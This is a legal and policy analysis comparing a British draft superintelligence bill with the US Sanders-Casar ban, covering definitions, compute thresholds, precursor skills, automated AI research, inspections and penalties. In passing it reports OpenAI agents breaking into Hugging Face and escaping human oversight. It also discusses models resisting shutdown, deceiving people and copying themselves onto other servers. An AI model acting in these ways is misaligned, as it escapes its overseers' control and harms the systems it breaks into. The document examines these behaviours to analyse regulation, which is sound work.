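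The British draft would let inspectors operate and test any AI system they needed to examine. They could stop the developer from watching the tests or keeping details of them, which would make it harder to train the next model to do well on them. Ministers could disclose only general conclusions that did not reveal the methods. A defendant facing prison would want to examine the test that produced the evidence, but the draft does not explain how a court should handle that request.

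The draft covers activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, so prosecutors would not always have to prove that one existed. A case could depend on research plans, internal messages and a company's public statements about its goals. For the offences of deploying or operating a superintelligence, prosecutors would have to prove that the system met the definition.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would be the hardest for Astra to meet, even though it requires a system only to match people. Astra might well meet the autonomy requirement, given how long OpenAI's agents pursued their goal without supervision in July. But a system must meet every requirement, and the freelance results suggest that Astra would not match human performance across most tasks.

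It is less clear whether today's AI can modify itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR's researchers would be obvious witnesses, but their estimate was about another company's models, and an AI that helps people build its successor may not be able to modify itself.

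Even if Astra does not meet the definition of superintelligence, it might still be illegal in the United States, because the ban bill also prohibits systems with any of six precursor characteristics.

### Why not count operations instead?

Legislators could avoid much of this argument by using a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set number of operations. S. 2938 does this for its testing programme, defining an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Landes, the Sanders-Casar bill has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for its pause, though not for its ban.

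Operations are fairly easy to count. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. The developer can do this calculation before training starts to find out whether the law applies, and an inspector can compare the answer with records of chip purchases and electricity use. At a trial, the main testimony could come from an engineer using logs, and nobody would need to define a domain or "serious damage".

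This makes thresholds attractive for international agreements, where countries do not trust one another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) proposed a treaty that would limit the number of operations used in training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. They thought the proposal would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it today, but warned that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it.

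In December 2026 Anthropic said that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would not be "advanced" under S. 2938, so Anthropic could deploy them without taking part in the testing programme, even though some are among the models that Hawley and Blumenthal most wanted to test.

A lower threshold would cover more models, but only for a while. If developers became three times as efficient every year, in two years they could achieve with about 10²⁵ operations what takes 10²⁶ now. A threshold that kept falling at that rate would eventually cover many small developers and ordinary research projects. It would also cover large models that are not dangerous, because the number of operations measures how much computation went into a model, not what the model can do.

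Both American thresholds also count only the computation used in training. A company can get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer or by running many copies together. More than 1,000 agents took part in the July incident, and running another thousand would not have added to the training total.

Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have foreseen that the number in their definition would become outdated. Their bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, and would require the department to recommend rules that account for gains in efficiency. But each new definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, and Congress passes very few of the measures its members introduce.

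### Too vague or too broad?

Some critics think the ban bills' definitions are too vague to enforce, and others think they are far too broad. The commentator Sam Raus argued in Townhall that no technical, scientific or legal definition could establish when a model had become superintelligent. He wanted policymakers to focus on what AI does, "not how intelligent it becomes".

American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids, and Landes noted that the ban needs a definition that would survive constitutional scrutiny. "Most domains" looks vulnerable to a challenge. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, but they have traditionally read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. A vague ban might therefore fail to stop the companies with the best lawyers, yet deter smaller developers from harmless work.

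The first complaint was that the definition was too broad. In response to the 3 September announcement, Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) warned that a ban on AI "equal to or exceeding human capabilities" could in theory cover the software in ordinary computers and phones. The column left out the requirement that the AI match or exceed humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, which excludes a calculator because it beats people only at arithmetic. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the wording covered only superintelligence, because AGI would also have met the definition.

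Gary Marcus, an AI expert who has testified before the Senate, also called the proposal "too broad" but found parts of it "defensible", according to RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026). A more precise definition would not fully satisfy him, because he also objected to the ban being permanent and to the United States stopping all research into superhuman AI while other countries continued.

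Reason raised a different objection, that the American bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The British draft does the same. This would be a strong argument for most products, because courts can compensate victims and punish offenders afterwards. It is weak for a system that could overthrow a government, because there might be no courts left. The objection is stronger if officials are bad at judging what a system could do, and the Astra example suggests they would often be unsure.

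The best argument for defining superintelligence by its consequences is that the definition can still apply when the technology changes. A law that named today's training methods or chips would miss a superintelligence built in some other way. Clause 3 would cover it, because a system that can disable the police is equally dangerous whatever its design. ControlAI's draft keeps this definition in the act and leaves more technical matters to regulations. The definition also comes close to what Raus asked for, since it depends on what a system can do and not on how clever it is.

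Courts already apply broad standards of this kind. British law defines dangerous driving partly as driving that falls far below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and that wording still works as cars change. However, jurors know what careful driving looks like, and courts have decided thousands of cases. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the first case might be the only one that matters, so a definition that survives technical change could still be very hard to apply.

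Test scores could help a court without deciding the case. The British draft would let ministers set test methods and thresholds for the precursor skills it restricts, such as hacking. Test results would then count as evidence of a material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence. Prosecutors could cite a high score, and a developer could try to show that it was misleading. The draft has no similar provision for evidence that a system is a superintelligence under clause 3, although a court would need such evidence most on that question.

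## Banning the steps that could lead to superintelligence

Both bills also restrict precursors, meaning the resources, abilities and lines of research that could lead to superintelligence. They do this because prosecutors would find it easiest to prove that a system was a superintelligence after someone had built it, when a conviction might achieve nothing. A system that met the British definition, for example, could disable the police who came to switch it off.

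Supporters also worry about speed. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that AI research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people (Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). If he is right, a lab could go from a legal model to an illegal one in less time than a police investigation takes.

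Laws often work this way. For example, many countries control chemicals that people can turn into illegal drugs. This approach is harder to apply to AI because some of the precursors in the two bills are abilities that companies are trying to sell.

### Compute

The British draft has three classes of precursor. The first is resources, but the draft names only compute, the capacity of chips designed mainly for AI work. The Home Secretary could add other resources.

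The draft sets no limit on how much compute a company may use, so it doesn't rely on counting operations, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. Instead, under clause 12, the Home Secretary would designate compute suppliers, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. Each designated supplier would have to record who its customers are, how much compute they get and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. It would also have to regularly report its total capacity and the share going to each of its largest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to tell the Home Secretary if it suspected that a customer was using its compute to commit an offence under the act.

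These registers would help inspectors decide where to look, but a supplier knows only what its customers tell it. A lab that described a training run as drug discovery would probably be registered as a drug discovery company. The bigger gap concerns labs with their own data centres. The Home Secretary could designate such a lab because it "controls" compute, but the register covers people to whom a supplier makes compute available, so the draft does not clearly require a lab to log its own training runs.

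### Skills

The second class is skills, of which clause 5 lists four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. An AI system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". It still counts as independent if a person merely gives it access or carries out its instructions.

ControlAI drafted the manipulation skill quite carefully, excluding conduct protected by the right to free expression, so an AI that persuaded someone to publish an unpopular opinion would not count. The wording on money and technology is much looser. The money skill includes "revenue-generating activity" that brings in enough to pay for services or staff. An AI agent that earned enough from freelance work to pay its own cloud bill would seem to have this skill, and companies build agents to do paid work. High-risk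 technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", a description that fits every car. A judge might exclude ordinary cars because the technology must also pose a substantial risk, but a carmaker that designs parts with AI would want the bill to be clearer about this.

Clause 13 would require the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against "material improvements" in these skills, meaning improvements that an expert in evaluating AI would consider meaningful. The Home Secretary would have to justify the precautions to Parliament in an assessment and review that assessment at least every six months. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for the listed skills. They would also have to manage other abilities that could carry over to the listed skills, such as programming, since a model that gets better at finding bugs will usually get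 better at exploiting them.

Failing to take the precautions would be an offence punishable by a fine. Clause 7(2) goes much further, because it treats any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a listed skill as helping to develop a superintelligence. Helping to develop one is the draft's main offence and carries the same maximum sentence as building one.

Suppose a British security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can fix the weaknesses it finds. Breaking into networks is a listed skill, and the clients' permission does not change what the model learns to do. If an expert considers the improvement meaningful, the company has intentionally done something that clause 7(2) counts as facilitating superintelligence. This would be true even if nobody at the company wanted to build a superintelligence, and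 the company could not use its clients' improved security as a defence.

A developer whose model got better at hacking by accident would have more of a defence, because prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. Clause 8 would make that easier by presuming a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever someone's work has materially improved a listed skill. But prosecutors would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

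The rule could make some of the AI Security Institute's own testing illegal, because the ban binds the state. Testers often build software around a model to find out how well it can hack at its best. If that software made the model a meaningfully better hacker, they might be committing the offence their tests are meant to help detect. An exemption for authorised testing would fix this, but the draft does not include one.

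### Accelerants

The third class, accelerants, covers research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research, and clause 14 makes intentionally pursuing it an offence. The definition includes having AI systems choose hypotheses, design and train models, generate training data or design AI chips.

All of this is illegal only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it decides or materially influences the aims or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage. An AI is therefore an accelerant if it picks its own experiments without a person approving them first, but not if it writes code to a researcher's design.

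The maximum sentence is again the same as for building a superintelligence. This rule is easier to defend than the rule on skills, because a lab can do a lot of AI research without giving up control of it, but would struggle to make a model more useful without improving any of the four skills.

None of these lists would apply until the Home Secretary made regulations. The act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the draft sets no deadline for the regulations it requires on compute, the four skills and automated AI research. A reluctant Home Secretary could therefore leave much of the act without effect for some time.

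### The American list

The US bill bans systems rather than improvements. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

Reason and Roll Call between them describe five of the six:

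- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be the ability to resist shutdown, since the sponsors' summary gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a capability that the new federal agency would require to be removed.

The one-trait rule makes this list much stricter than the British one. A British company could keep selling a model that was already good at hacking, as long as it was not a superintelligence, and would break the law only by making it better. An American company could not keep the same model on its servers. The word "possess" could also apply to a university that downloaded a model to study it, and "fund" to whoever paid for the research.

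### Would the bills outlaw today's AI?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason that the American bill would outlaw the AI that leading labs develop today, citing the sponsors' words as evidence. In the press release announcing the bill, Sanders and Casar said that AI models can get round restrictions "to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the traits listed in the bill. According to the release, models can also create "never-before-seen viruses", which is close to a third listed trait.

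Although a press release doesn't prove what a model can do, the evidence on hacking is strong because OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If Reason's reading of the bill is right, hacking alone would make the models involved illegal.

Automated research is a more debatable case. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", with people supervising. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" that works under human direction and can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

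A defence lawyer could argue that these systems automate only some tasks, while the bill refers to "the process" of AI research. An assistant that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction has not replaced a research department. That seems a reasonable reading of "automate", though Schlangen thought the word clearly covered today's models.

It would not settle the matter, because a model that can "greatly accelerate" research is also illegal. The best evidence on whether AI does this is METR's 5 November estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone raised the rate to more than one and a half times its earlier level. Most people would call that a great acceleration in their own work. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear goals, and progress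 on vaguer problems may not have sped up as much.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This is compatible with Schlangen's claim, which was about the leading labs. A small model that answers questions about train times has no obvious precursor trait. But even a weak chatbot can write a convincing scam email, so the bill could cover most chatbots unless it limits the precursor trait of deception to something like deceiving people on the system's own initiative.

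Schlangen is probably right about the most capable American models. They could stay on sale in Britain, but labs would have to change how they work there. Giving Claude a high-level prompt and letting it do most of a task would probably count as material autonomy, because nobody approves the methods at each stage. OpenAI says it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is very close to what clause 6 describes. If it pursued that goal in Britain, prosecutors could probably rely on its public statements as evidence, without needing its internal emails.

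### The supporters' reply

The American sponsors treat the bill's effect on current AI work as intentional. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI developing new AI "instead of humans". The release cites what models can already do as the reason for acting. Someone who thinks the labs are already close to losing control would see no point in a ban that affected none of their current work.

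This is a good answer to the complaint that the bill goes too far by mistake, but it fits less well with how Casar has described the bill elsewhere. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he stressed that he wanted companies to pause only the most advanced systems, and he has told reporters that AI could bring medical breakthroughs. But the precursor rule would apply to models that people already use, including for medical research. "Instead of humans" is also narrower than the bill's wording, which would also ban a model that only helped human researchers work much faster.

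The rule would also undermine the idea of a temporary pause. The sponsors have not announced an end date for the ban on precursor traits, so a lab that waited for the new department's rules might still be barred from building its planned model, because that model would be able to speed up AI research.

Companies might be able to keep some models by removing the forbidden abilities, since the department could supervise the work. Training a model to refuse hacking requests would not be enough, because the bill covers what a system can do, and users often find ways around refusals.

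### Narrower proposals on automated AI research

In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Casar then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. The ban would last until people had better control of the situation.

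Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced the ban bill, Representative Ro Khanna was already planning a broad AI bill with a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Democrats who disagree about banning superintelligence may find it easier to agree on this temporary ban.

A skinny bill would still need to define "recursive self-improvement", and AI companies do not agree on what the term means. Some use it for any contribution by AI to making models better. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that this has been going on for years, because researchers have long used one generation of models to help write code for the next. A ban based on this definition would outlaw ordinary programming tools. Others use the term only when AI improves itself with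 no human involvement, and a ban based on that definition would leave all of today's research alone. None of the leading labs says it has achieved self-improvement without human involvement, although Elon Musk said in March that his company xAI might fully automate the process by the end of 2026, and by 2027 at the latest.

When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which is little help because it uses the term once and never defines it. If Casar reused its wording on automating or greatly accelerating research, the skinny bill would still threaten the labs' best models, despite dropping five of the six traits. The British test of material autonomy is a better starting point because it distinguishes an AI that helps with research from one that directs it.

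Other proposals would have the government measure automated AI research before deciding whether to stop it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would direct federal officials to track such research. Whitesides's office presented the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank IFP, recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, write guidelines on managing rapid improvements. It also recommends that CAISI and the industry develop ways to verify what happens inside a data centre.

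A 2026 paper by Chan, Clark, Pachocki, Hinton and others calls for ways to both monitor automated AI research and slow it down. The combination makes sense, because seeing research speed up would help officials little if they had no power to slow it, and they would need good information to know when to use that power. It would also let current work continue. But officials might wait for clearer evidence until it was too late, which is the argument for banning precursors.

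### A working week at an AI lab

The table below shows how the three bans would apply to ordinary work at a leading lab, assuming the British regulations are in force. It leaves out the American pause, which would stop some of this work anyway.

| Work | British draft | US precursor rule | Casar's narrower ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer gets a model's help with training code and checks the result | Legal | Illegal if the model can greatly accelerate AI research | Depends on the definition |
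| Agents choose and run experiments for the next model over a weekend | Illegal unless a person approves each stage first | Illegal if the agents can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably illegal |
| A team trains a model to find security holes | Illegal if its hacking skill improves materially | Illegal if the model can hack | Legal |
| The lab trains a more capable general model | Risky if any listed skill improves materially | Illegal if the model has any listed trait | Legal if people lead the research |
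| The lab rents more chips | Legal, but a designated supplier logs it | Legal | Legal |
| Customers keep using last year's model | Legal | Illegal if the model has any listed trait | Depends on whether the ban covers use |

The monitoring act would forbid none of this, though officials would want to know about the weekend experiments.

The engineer in the first row shows the main difference between the two ban bills. Under the American rule, having the model is itself the offence, however carefully she checks the code. The British draft lets her use a very capable model as long as she makes the decisions. This allows much more useful work, but inspectors would need to know who decided what, which they could not learn from a record of chips.

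The weekend experiments would be the hardest to police in Britain. A researcher cannot approve an experiment on Friday if an agent won't plan it until Sunday, so someone would have to come in to read and approve each plan. After a few weeks, that person might well start approving plans without reading them. Clause 5, on skills, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6, on research, has no such rule. ControlAI could close the loophole by adding one.

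## Offences, inspections and powers to shut systems down

Suppose a British AI lab breaks the rule on automated AI research in ControlAI's draft by letting its agents choose and run experiments without approval. The maximum sentence is life in prison, but officials would first have to find out about the experiments, get into the building, stop the work and prove what the staff had intended. ControlAI had this version ready by May 2026, four months before Alex Sobel introduced the bill, so Parliament may print a different text.

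### How officials would find out

The company that rents chips to the lab might not notice anything unusual, so the most likely informant is someone who works at the lab. The Home Secretary would have to set up a whistleblowing scheme with anonymous channels to a law enforcement authority. The scheme would make retaliation a crime and give immunity to people who reported in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

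The lab could also report itself. Clause 23 requires a scheme to ensure that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidents. Without one, a lab whose model had unexpectedly become much better at hacking would have a strong reason to keep quiet. But the scheme would protect only those who had taken certain precautions, so a lab that had skipped them might still prefer to hide the accident. Offenders could also reduce their liability by giving useful information about someone else's offence before they came under investigation. Competition regulators make similar offers to members of price-fixing cartels.

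The act would come into force after three months, but the Home Secretary could take six months to set up the two schemes. For up to three months, a researcher who committed an offence that carries a life sentence would therefore have no immunity for reporting it.

### Inspections without a warrant

Officials could then carry out a "challenge inspection". The Home Secretary would authorise it without going to a judge, and the draft does not require warning. An inspector could arrive at a reasonable time, show proof of authority, copy records and demand explanations. The lab would also have to give technical help with the unobserved tests of its AI system.

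The Home Secretary would not need any suspicion to inspect a lab that already had monitoring duties under the act. Inspecting anyone else would require reasonable grounds to suspect either the main development offence or automated AI research. Suspicion that someone was deploying or operating a superintelligence would not be enough, although both would be offences. A company that bought a foreign system and ran it in Britain might therefore escape inspection.

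Inspectors could not enter premises used mainly as a private home. This is a sensible protection, but a researcher can direct a training run in a distant data centre from home, and inspectors would then have to start with the data centre.

### Ordering a lab to stop

The draft would let the Home Secretary give three kinds of order.

| Order | What the Home Secretary must reasonably believe | Longest duration |
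|---|---|---|
| Preservation notice: keep data or equipment | It may be relevant to an investigation or to other work under the act | No limit |
| Suspension notice: stop an activity or stop using a system | The recipient has broken the act or is likely to, and continuing creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence | No limit |
| Emergency direction: stop, change or restrict an activity or system, or take other necessary steps | A restricted skill, such as hacking, has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, and the direction is necessary | Six months, renewable |

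The lab in the example could expect a preservation notice for its logs and a suspension notice for its agents.

An emergency direction can apply to a lab that has not broken any rule, so it comes with more safeguards. The Home Secretary would have to consider whether something less restrictive would work, and could renew the direction only after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. Suspension notices have neither safeguard, so the Home Secretary could stop a lab for two years with a single notice and never explain it to Parliament. The draft does not give the lab a right of appeal, though the lab could still ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful.

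Anyone who ignored one of these orders or obstructed an inspector could get up to two years in prison, a fine or both. A lab that thought it was close to superintelligence might take that risk, but prosecutors could probably also charge it with the main offence, which is a better deterrent.

The Home Secretary could give an emergency direction only to someone who had developed the AI system or was operating it. If a model copied itself onto another company's servers, it is not clear that the Home Secretary could direct that company. The Home Secretary would have to prepare plans for such emergencies, covering the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police, and rehearse them at least every six months.

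### Proving intention or recklessness

Prosecutors could base the main charge, under clause 7, on either intention or recklessness. Intention would be easier to prove than it sounds, because the draft counts automated AI research as helping to develop a superintelligence. Prosecutors could therefore argue that they need only show that a lab meant its agents to do such research. The lab could not defend itself by saying that the work was a sideline to other research.

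Recklessness would depend partly on what a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done, so the standard would be higher for a large lab than for a student with a laptop. The court would also consider whether the developer had ignored warnings or test results.

Clause 8 makes recklessness much easier to prove if the developer skipped a precaution that the regulations required. For example, an engineer might switch off a required filter on the training data to save a week, and the model might then become much better at hacking. The draft's intended penalty for switching off the filter is a fine. But if the missing filter was connected with the risk of developing a superintelligence, it would also establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the engineer could then face a life sentence.

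This would give developers a strong reason to follow the rules, but the rules haven't been written yet. Under the draft's usual procedure, the Home Secretary's regulations would stand unless either House objected, so someone could be imprisoned partly on the basis of regulations that MPs had never voted on.

Prosecutors would have to prove intention to convict someone of deploying or operating a superintelligence. Clause 9 does not make clear whether the defendant must also have known what the system was. If knowledge is not required, a customer who used a superintelligence in good faith could be guilty. If it is required, a company that carelessly released one could be guilty only of developing it.

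### Who would go to prison

Clause 22 applies to anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence or takes part in the work. At the lab in the example, it could cover the chief executive who allowed the weekend experiments and the technician who kept the computers running.

To use the defence in clause 22, the technician would have to show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. They might well be able to show the first two, but the third is harder because people do not usually take steps against something they have no reason to suspect.

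When sentencing, the court would have to consider each offender's role, seniority and cooperation, so a technician should get a much lighter sentence than the chief executive. It would also consider any steps the offender took to reduce the risk, so safety work that was no defence at trial could still shorten the sentence.

### Fines and destroyed models

A company convicted of the main offence would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion. For each day the offence continued, the court could add up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover, which in this example is about £2.7 million a day, or £1 billion over a year. The £18 million maximum would apply only to companies with a turnover below £180 million, and it could easily bankrupt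 a start-up.

Using the previous year's turnover would favour fast-growing companies, as AI companies often are. If the same company had a turnover of £5 billion the year before, the maximum fine would fall to £500 million. The calculation also counts only the convicted company's turnover, so a fine based on a foreign parent's revenue would probably require convicting the parent as well as its British subsidiary.

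Investors who expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might treat even £2 billion as a cost of doing business. They would find the forfeiture rule harder to ignore. After a conviction, the court would have to order the company to hand over the model, its training data, the code, the hardware and any copies relevant to the offence. It would then have to order them destroyed, except for items needed as evidence or for an investigation. Destroying the model makes sense because anyone who got hold of it could repeat the danger, but destroying the hardware seems wasteful when a hospital or university could use the chips for something harmless.

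### Mistakes in the draft

Several cross-references in the draft are wrong. Clause 20 sets a fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but that subsection covers the Home Secretary's duty to review the government's own assessment. The offence of failing to take precautions is in clause 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty.

The other serious mistake affects whistleblowers. They are immune from prosecution "under this Part", which means Part 4, on enforcement, but the offences of developing superintelligence and doing automated AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. A researcher who reported a project after working on it could therefore still face a life sentence for the work, which defeats the purpose of the scheme.

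British courts can correct an obvious drafting error in an act, but they are reluctant to do so when the correction would make someone guilty of a crime. They would have less trouble with the references to the nonexistent clause 14(1), because clause 14 creates only one offence. A parliamentary committee could quickly fix all of these mistakes, but Sobel's bill may never reach one.

### An American department

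The US bill would leave enforcement to a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its staff would monitor the most capable models from development onwards and inspect them before release. They could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide.

The pause on advanced AI would start at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

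The pause would therefore begin before the department had inspectors to enforce it. Prosecutors could presumably still bring cases, but they would depend on whistleblowers and on what companies chose to publish. The pause could last a long time. The Department of Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, opened about two months after Congress created it, but the government built it mainly from existing agencies. The AI department would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and opponents of AI in Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund those staff.

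A president who wanted the pause to end could hurry the hiring and appoint a secretary who favoured weak rules. This is a real risk, given Trump's view that whichever country wins superintelligence wins outright. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column against the bill, warned that politics could influence the department's decisions about which systems may proceed. It also argued that the federal government runs complicated institutions badly, citing the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in the 2025 fiscal year, but admitted that this does not prove an AI regulator would fail.

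An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The board could warn that a model was dangerous, but the department would decide. In their September press release, the sponsors said the advice would come from the "most knowledgeable scientists in our country". Many of those scientists work for the companies the department would regulate, so the board would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

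### Twenty years for recklessness

Individuals who broke the American ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as an order to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently bar it from doing business. Tom's Guide reports a milder penalty, the loss of authorisation to operate, along with possible forfeiture of intellectual property and other assets.

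The difference would matter little to a company that only makes AI models. But Google also runs a search engine and an email service, and courts might be very reluctant to dissolve it because that would punish millions of users who had nothing to do with the offence. A large fine of the British kind might deter Google more, because its managers would expect a court to impose it.

Del Schlangen objected in Reason that the American bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers and people outside the companies would be at risk of these penalties. The bill therefore seems more lenient than the British draft towards ordinary employees such as the technician.

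In their summary, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defend the sentence as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Casar went further, saying that the penalty for "building a nuclear weapon" without authorisation was the same, according to Common Dreams. The comparison makes sense if superintelligence could kill as many people as the sponsors fear.

Casar's comparison with the Atomic Energy Act supports the length of the sentence better than it supports punishing recklessness. The Act applies to people who "knowingly" take part in developing an atomic weapon. Its minimum sentence is 25 years, so Casar understated the penalty. Nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident, but AI developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

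There is still a good case for punishing recklessness. Both countries already imprison people who kill through extreme carelessness. If prosecutors always had to prove intention, a company could race towards superintelligence and then defend itself by saying it had only meant to build a better chatbot.

The problem is mainly that recklessness is enough for a conviction under the ban on precursors. A manager who released a useful model after careless testing could face prison because it turned out to be good at hacking. The sponsors could address most of Schlangen's objection by requiring proof of intention for precursors and keeping recklessness for superintelligence itself.

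### Switching off data centres

Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was much narrower than either ban. Ministers could have used its shutdown power only as a last resort, during AI security and operational emergencies, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Sobel argued that superintelligent AI outside human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and called the gap between such threats and Britain's preparedness "untenable".

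This power would have let ministers order a data centre to shut down if an AI system had spread to another company's servers, a case that ControlAI's emergency directions might miss. Ministers would not have needed to work out first who had developed or was operating the system, or to prove that anyone had committed a crime.

The amendment also defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI said this could be the first legal definition of the term. If ministers had to show that a system met all three conditions before acting, they could not have used the power in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped human oversight but did not upend international stability.

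Turning off a data centre can do a lot of damage, because the same building may hold hospital records and run payment systems. A hostile state might try to fake an AI emergency to trick the government into causing this damage. Shutting down a single AI system, which the amendment would also have allowed, is safer if officials can isolate it in time. But they would have to find it first, and OpenAI was slow to notice even the July breach.

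Ministers, who rejected the idea, could argue that they have little need for such a power. The bill they introduced in November 2025 already contained a power to direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, in response to threats to national security. That general power might be enough to get a data centre switched off. Under Sobel's version, owners would have known beforehand that they might have to switch one off, and would have had a reason to work out how.

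## Whether one country's ban can work

A national ban applies only within that country's borders. A company barred from building superintelligence in London can try in Zurich, and labs in other countries can continue their work. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, raised the second problem when Sanders and Casar announced the American bill. He said China would keep developing advanced AI, so the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" without removing any of the underlying risks.

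The objection to a ban in one country is stronger if the bills' supporters are right about the danger. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence built in any country would threaten every other. If so, a British ban would not protect Britain from a system built in California. It might make things worse, because the companies that obey such a law are probably the more careful ones. A country without leading labs would also have fewer people who understand the technology, and less influence over those who build it.

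### Who the British draft would cover

Suppose a company employs 200 researchers in London who design a model, write the code and start the training run, but nearly all the calculations happen on rented computers in Texas. Under clause 38 of ControlAI's draft, the company commits an offence only if it carries out the forbidden activities in the UK. Activities count as carried out in the UK if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there.

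Prosecutors would probably win, because the clause does not require every kind of step to happen in Britain. The defence would argue that most of the work, measured by cost or by computation, was done in the United States. The draft doesn't define "substantial", so a court would have to decide what it means.

Other arrangements would give different results.

| Arrangement | Likely result under clause 38 |
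|---|---|
| London researchers train a model on computers in Texas | Covered, because much of the technical work is British |
| Researchers in Zurich rent a British data centre for the training run | Covered, because the computation is British |
| A Californian parent company sets the goals and budget of its London lab | Covers the parent as well as the lab |
| London directors approve the budget of a lab whose staff and computers are all in Zurich | Unclear |
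| The whole company moves to Zurich | Not covered |

The fourth case is unclear because the court may consider funding decisions only when deciding whether someone directed activities in the UK, and the research is in Switzerland. Prosecutors could argue that the directors facilitated superintelligence by approving the money in London.

Even when the law covers a company, officials might struggle to prove a violation. The Home Secretary could send inspectors to the company's London office, but not to Texas, where the training logs are. British officials would need help from American authorities, who might not regard the work as a crime.

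If a company moved to Zurich, a British researcher who moved with it could legally continue the work there. For the past 25 years, however, British law on biological weapons has also applied to what British nationals do abroad. ControlAI could copy that rule. It might deter researchers who hoped to come home one day, though it would not affect their foreign colleagues.

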